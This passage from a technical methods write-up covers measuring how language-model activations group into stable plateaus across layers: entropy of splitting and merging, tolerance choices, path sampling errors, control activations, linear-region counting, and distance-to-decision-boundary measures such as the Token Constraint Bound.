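| Near zero | Near zero | Sharpening if the maximum slope rises |

For example, suppose eight activations form these groups:

| Layer | Groups |
|---|---|
| 10 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} |
| 20 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} |

If an activation was in the first group at layer 10, we need 0 bits to specify its group at layer 20, because there is only one possibility. If it was in the second group, it could be in either of two equally large groups at layer 20, so we need 1 bit. Each case covers half the activations, so the average is 0.5 bits of splitting. The group at layer 20 always determines the group at layer 10, so there are 0 bits of merging.

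Now suppose the groups at layer 20 are {1, 2, 5, 6}, {3, 4} and {7, 8}. Their sizes are the same as before, but there is now 1 bit of splitting and 0.5 bits of merging. Group sizes can't distinguish the two cases, because they determine only the difference between splitting and merging:

H(Q) − H(P) = H(Q | P) − H(P | Q)

Here H(P) is the entropy of a grouping, the number of bits needed to identify an activation's group without any other information. Reporting H(P(m)) is also useful because it shows when groups can't split further, because every activation has its own, or can't merge further, because all activations are already in one group.

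The conditional entropy also gives little weight to rare splits. If a group of 10 activations out of 1,000 divides in half, that split adds only 0.01 bits. A researcher should therefore look at which groups divided as well as the total.

### Tolerances and growing activations

P(m) depends on how close two outputs must be to share a group, so the remedy is to repeat the analysis over a wide range of tolerances. Nonaka's student thesis proposal, *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (2026), gives a suitable definition. The plateau around an activation a is the connected set of activations, including a, whose outputs lie within a radius r of a's output. Nonaka proves that the plateau for a smaller radius always lies inside the plateau for a larger one, so the plateaus for a series of radii can serve as contour lines, which are far apart where the output is flat and close together at a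 boundary.

Nonaka also suggests that the continuity of each layer helps explain why plateaus get larger with more layers. Continuity alone isn't enough, because a layer that doubles every distance is continuous but shrinks every plateau defined by a fixed radius.

Repeating the analysis with different cut-offs also shows whether a particular layer creates a split. If one layer creates a boundary abruptly, the boundary should appear at that layer for a wide range of cut-offs. In the earlier example of two boundaries that sharpen at different rates, the slower one would appear at different layers depending on the cut-off.

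A fixed tolerance causes problems when activations grow with depth. Giglemiani and colleagues used a distance of 20 to mark the end of a plateau, which worked because they compared different starting points at a single readout layer. But if all distances grew by 5% per layer, they would be about 2.65 times as large after 20 layers, and a tolerance that started at half the typical distance would end at about a fifth of it. Groups would then break up even though the activations kept the same relative positions.

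To avoid this, we can set the tolerance at each layer to a fraction of the median distance between that layer's outputs. But two groups can then appear to merge only because the other distances grew faster. Recording the unscaled distances as well shows whether the groups actually moved closer together.

### Errors along a path

A path with 50 evenly spaced points, like those Janiak and colleagues used, would hide most of the sharpening in the two-attractor map. After ten layers, the true maximum slope is 58, but 50 points give only 42. After 16 layers, the true maximum is 657, but the measured slope can't exceed 49, so the sharpening seems to have almost stopped. Two boundaries between neighbouring points would also look like one. Adding points wherever the output changes fastest reduces these errors. Another 48 points inside the steepest step raise the limit there to 2,401. One can also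 calculate the slope directly by differentiation.

Averaging over pairs can create an apparent region that no single pair has. Suppose half the pairs jump from 0 to 1 at t = 0.3 and the other half at t = 0.7. The mean curve then has a plateau at 0.5 between the two jumps, although each pair crosses only one boundary. It is safer to record the position and height of each pair's peaks, follow them from layer to layer, and average only afterwards.

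A straight path can also leave the range of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues had trouble with straight lines because the vectors at the far ends became very long. In models that normalise what each block adds, a block's contribution to such a long vector is relatively small and nearly constant, so the layers seem to do almost nothing. The circular paths that Finlayson and colleagues used instead keep the length constant, but they can still pass through unnatural directions between two natural activations. P(m) doesn't have this problem if all its activations come from real text.

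A third region may not show up in the distances from the two endpoints, but it does show up in the speed. Another check is to calculate the distance between every pair of outputs on the path and arrange the results in a square table. Each plateau appears as a block of small distances along the diagonal, so a third region adds a third block.

The last source of error is confusing a layer's depth with the number of layers the altered activation passes through. The remedy is to repeat the measurement for every patching layer and compare pairs of patching and readout layers that are the same distance apart, as Shinkle and Heimersheim did for plateau sharpness. A 36-layer model has 630 pairs in total, but one run covers all the readout layers after a given patching layer, so 35 runs per activation are enough. The path changes with the patching layer, but the groupings are still comparable because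 they contain the same prompts.

### Controls

The first control is an untrained model with the same architecture. Its curves should be nearly straight, so its outputs should have no natural groups. Any entropy it produces shows how much apparent splitting or merging comes from the grouping method.

Synthetic activations test whether a result depends on real text. Finlayson and colleagues used three kinds:

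- Norm-matched activations point in random directions, but their lengths have the same mean and variance as those of natural activations.
- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a randomly chosen natural activation. This preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but breaks the relationships between coordinates.
- Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, so they also preserve the correlations between coordinates.

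Gaussian activations are a stricter control than shuffled ones because they were harder to tell apart from natural activations. At the best layer in each of the three models, the natural activation still grew in length by a larger factor than the Gaussian one in 96.5% to 99.7% of comparisons.

If a layer splits Gaussian activations as much as natural ones, the split probably has little to do with the distinctions in real text. A split of zero for the Gaussian control is ambiguous, because synthetic activations mostly share one low-speed area and may all be in one group from the start. H(P(m)) would show whether they are.

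The method also needs to be tested on a case with a known answer, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did with a toy network whose features were known. A suitable case is the earlier stack of four two-attractor layers followed by a layer with an additional steep rise. With a tolerance of 0.2, the method should first detect the split between the inputs 0.3 and 0.4 at the fifth layer.

### When is it possible to count linear regions exactly?

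An exact count of linear regions would show whether they split when stable regions do. AffineLens can provide this count for a trained network if every operation is piecewise linear. Wei and colleagues include fully connected and convolutional layers, pooling, residual connections, and ReLU-like units that have one slope for inputs above zero and another for inputs below. Batch normalisation also qualifies after training, when its statistics no longer change. Softmax attention, GELU units and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear.

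Enumeration is also limited by the number of dimensions. A ReLU layer with 4,096 units can divide a line into at most 4,097 regions, a plane into at most about 8.4 million, and a three-dimensional space into at most about 11.5 billion. Enumerating every region of an activation space with hundreds of dimensions is therefore infeasible.

The linear regions of a single ReLU block are easy to find along a straight path through its input space. Each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the path, so the unit switches on or off at most once, at a point we can calculate from the input's values at the two ends. Sorting these points gives every linear region on the path. This could work for one MLP block at a time in a language model with ReLUs, if the straight path is drawn after the layer normalisation.

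Random sampling is a poor substitute for enumeration because, as Wei and colleagues point out, it can miss small regions, especially those close to a decision boundary. These regions matter most for the link with stable regions.

### How close is a final activation to a different prediction?

At the last layer, we can also group activations by their top predicted token, which requires no tolerance. But this grouping doesn't distinguish activations next to a decision boundary from those far from it, so we also need to measure distance to the boundary.

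Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose the Token Constraint Bound as a safety margin around the final activation. The title of the version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is *How Stable Is the Next Token?*. The bound is

δ = ε / ‖J‖, with ‖J‖² = Σ_i p_i² ‖w_i − μ‖²

where p_i is the probability of token i, w_i is its vector in the unembedding, and μ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. J is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the final activation, and ‖J‖ is its Frobenius norm. The formula follows from the softmax, because a small step v changes p_i by about p_i(w_i − μ)·v. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable change in the vector of probabilities. Liu and colleagues always set it to 1, since they only compare values of δ with each other.

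On Llama-3.1-8B, the bound correlated strongly (r = 0.95) with the effective vocabulary size, 1/Σp_i², across 309 varied prompts. This size is large when many tokens are about equally likely. Across 360 prompts with confident predictions, the correlation was only 0.08, and the bound instead rose with the gap between the top two scores (r = 0.62).

A large bound doesn't mean the answer is right. On one maths problem, adding the irrelevant fact that a worker works seven days a week reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% but raised the bound from 8.2 to 47.0. In another comparison, Liu and colleagues selected prompts for both accuracy and a high bound. When they varied the wording slightly, the worst-case accuracy was 65%, against 40% for prompts selected by the probability of the right answer. Average accuracy was almost the same for both sets of prompts.

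Although Liu and colleagues describe the bound as the largest change a prediction can withstand, it measures how fast the probabilities change, which is different from the distance to a new top token. The difference is clear with only two tokens, whose vectors are a distance of 1 apart:

| Probability of the top token | Distance to a different top token | Token Constraint Bound (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
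| 50% | 0 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 71 |

At 50%, any step in the right direction changes the top token, but the bound is still 2.8. With 100 equally likely tokens, the bound is even larger if their vectors are spread around the mean at a similar distance, because each probability is small and changes slowly. The same problem appeared on varied prompts, where the bound tended to be larger when the gap between the top two scores was smaller (r = −0.40).

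The distance itself is easy to calculate at the last layer, since each token's cell has flat sides. If k is the top token and s_j is the score of token j, the distance to the nearest side is the smallest value of

(s_k − s_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖

over all other tokens j. This applies to the vector that enters the unembedding, after the final normalisation.

At earlier layers, decision boundaries can be curved, so finding them requires a search. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) alters a hidden state in a series of steps chosen to disrupt the prediction. It records how large the change is when the top token switches, a measure it calls "epsilon-to-flip". This kind of search gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest boundary, because a shorter step in another direction might also change the prediction.
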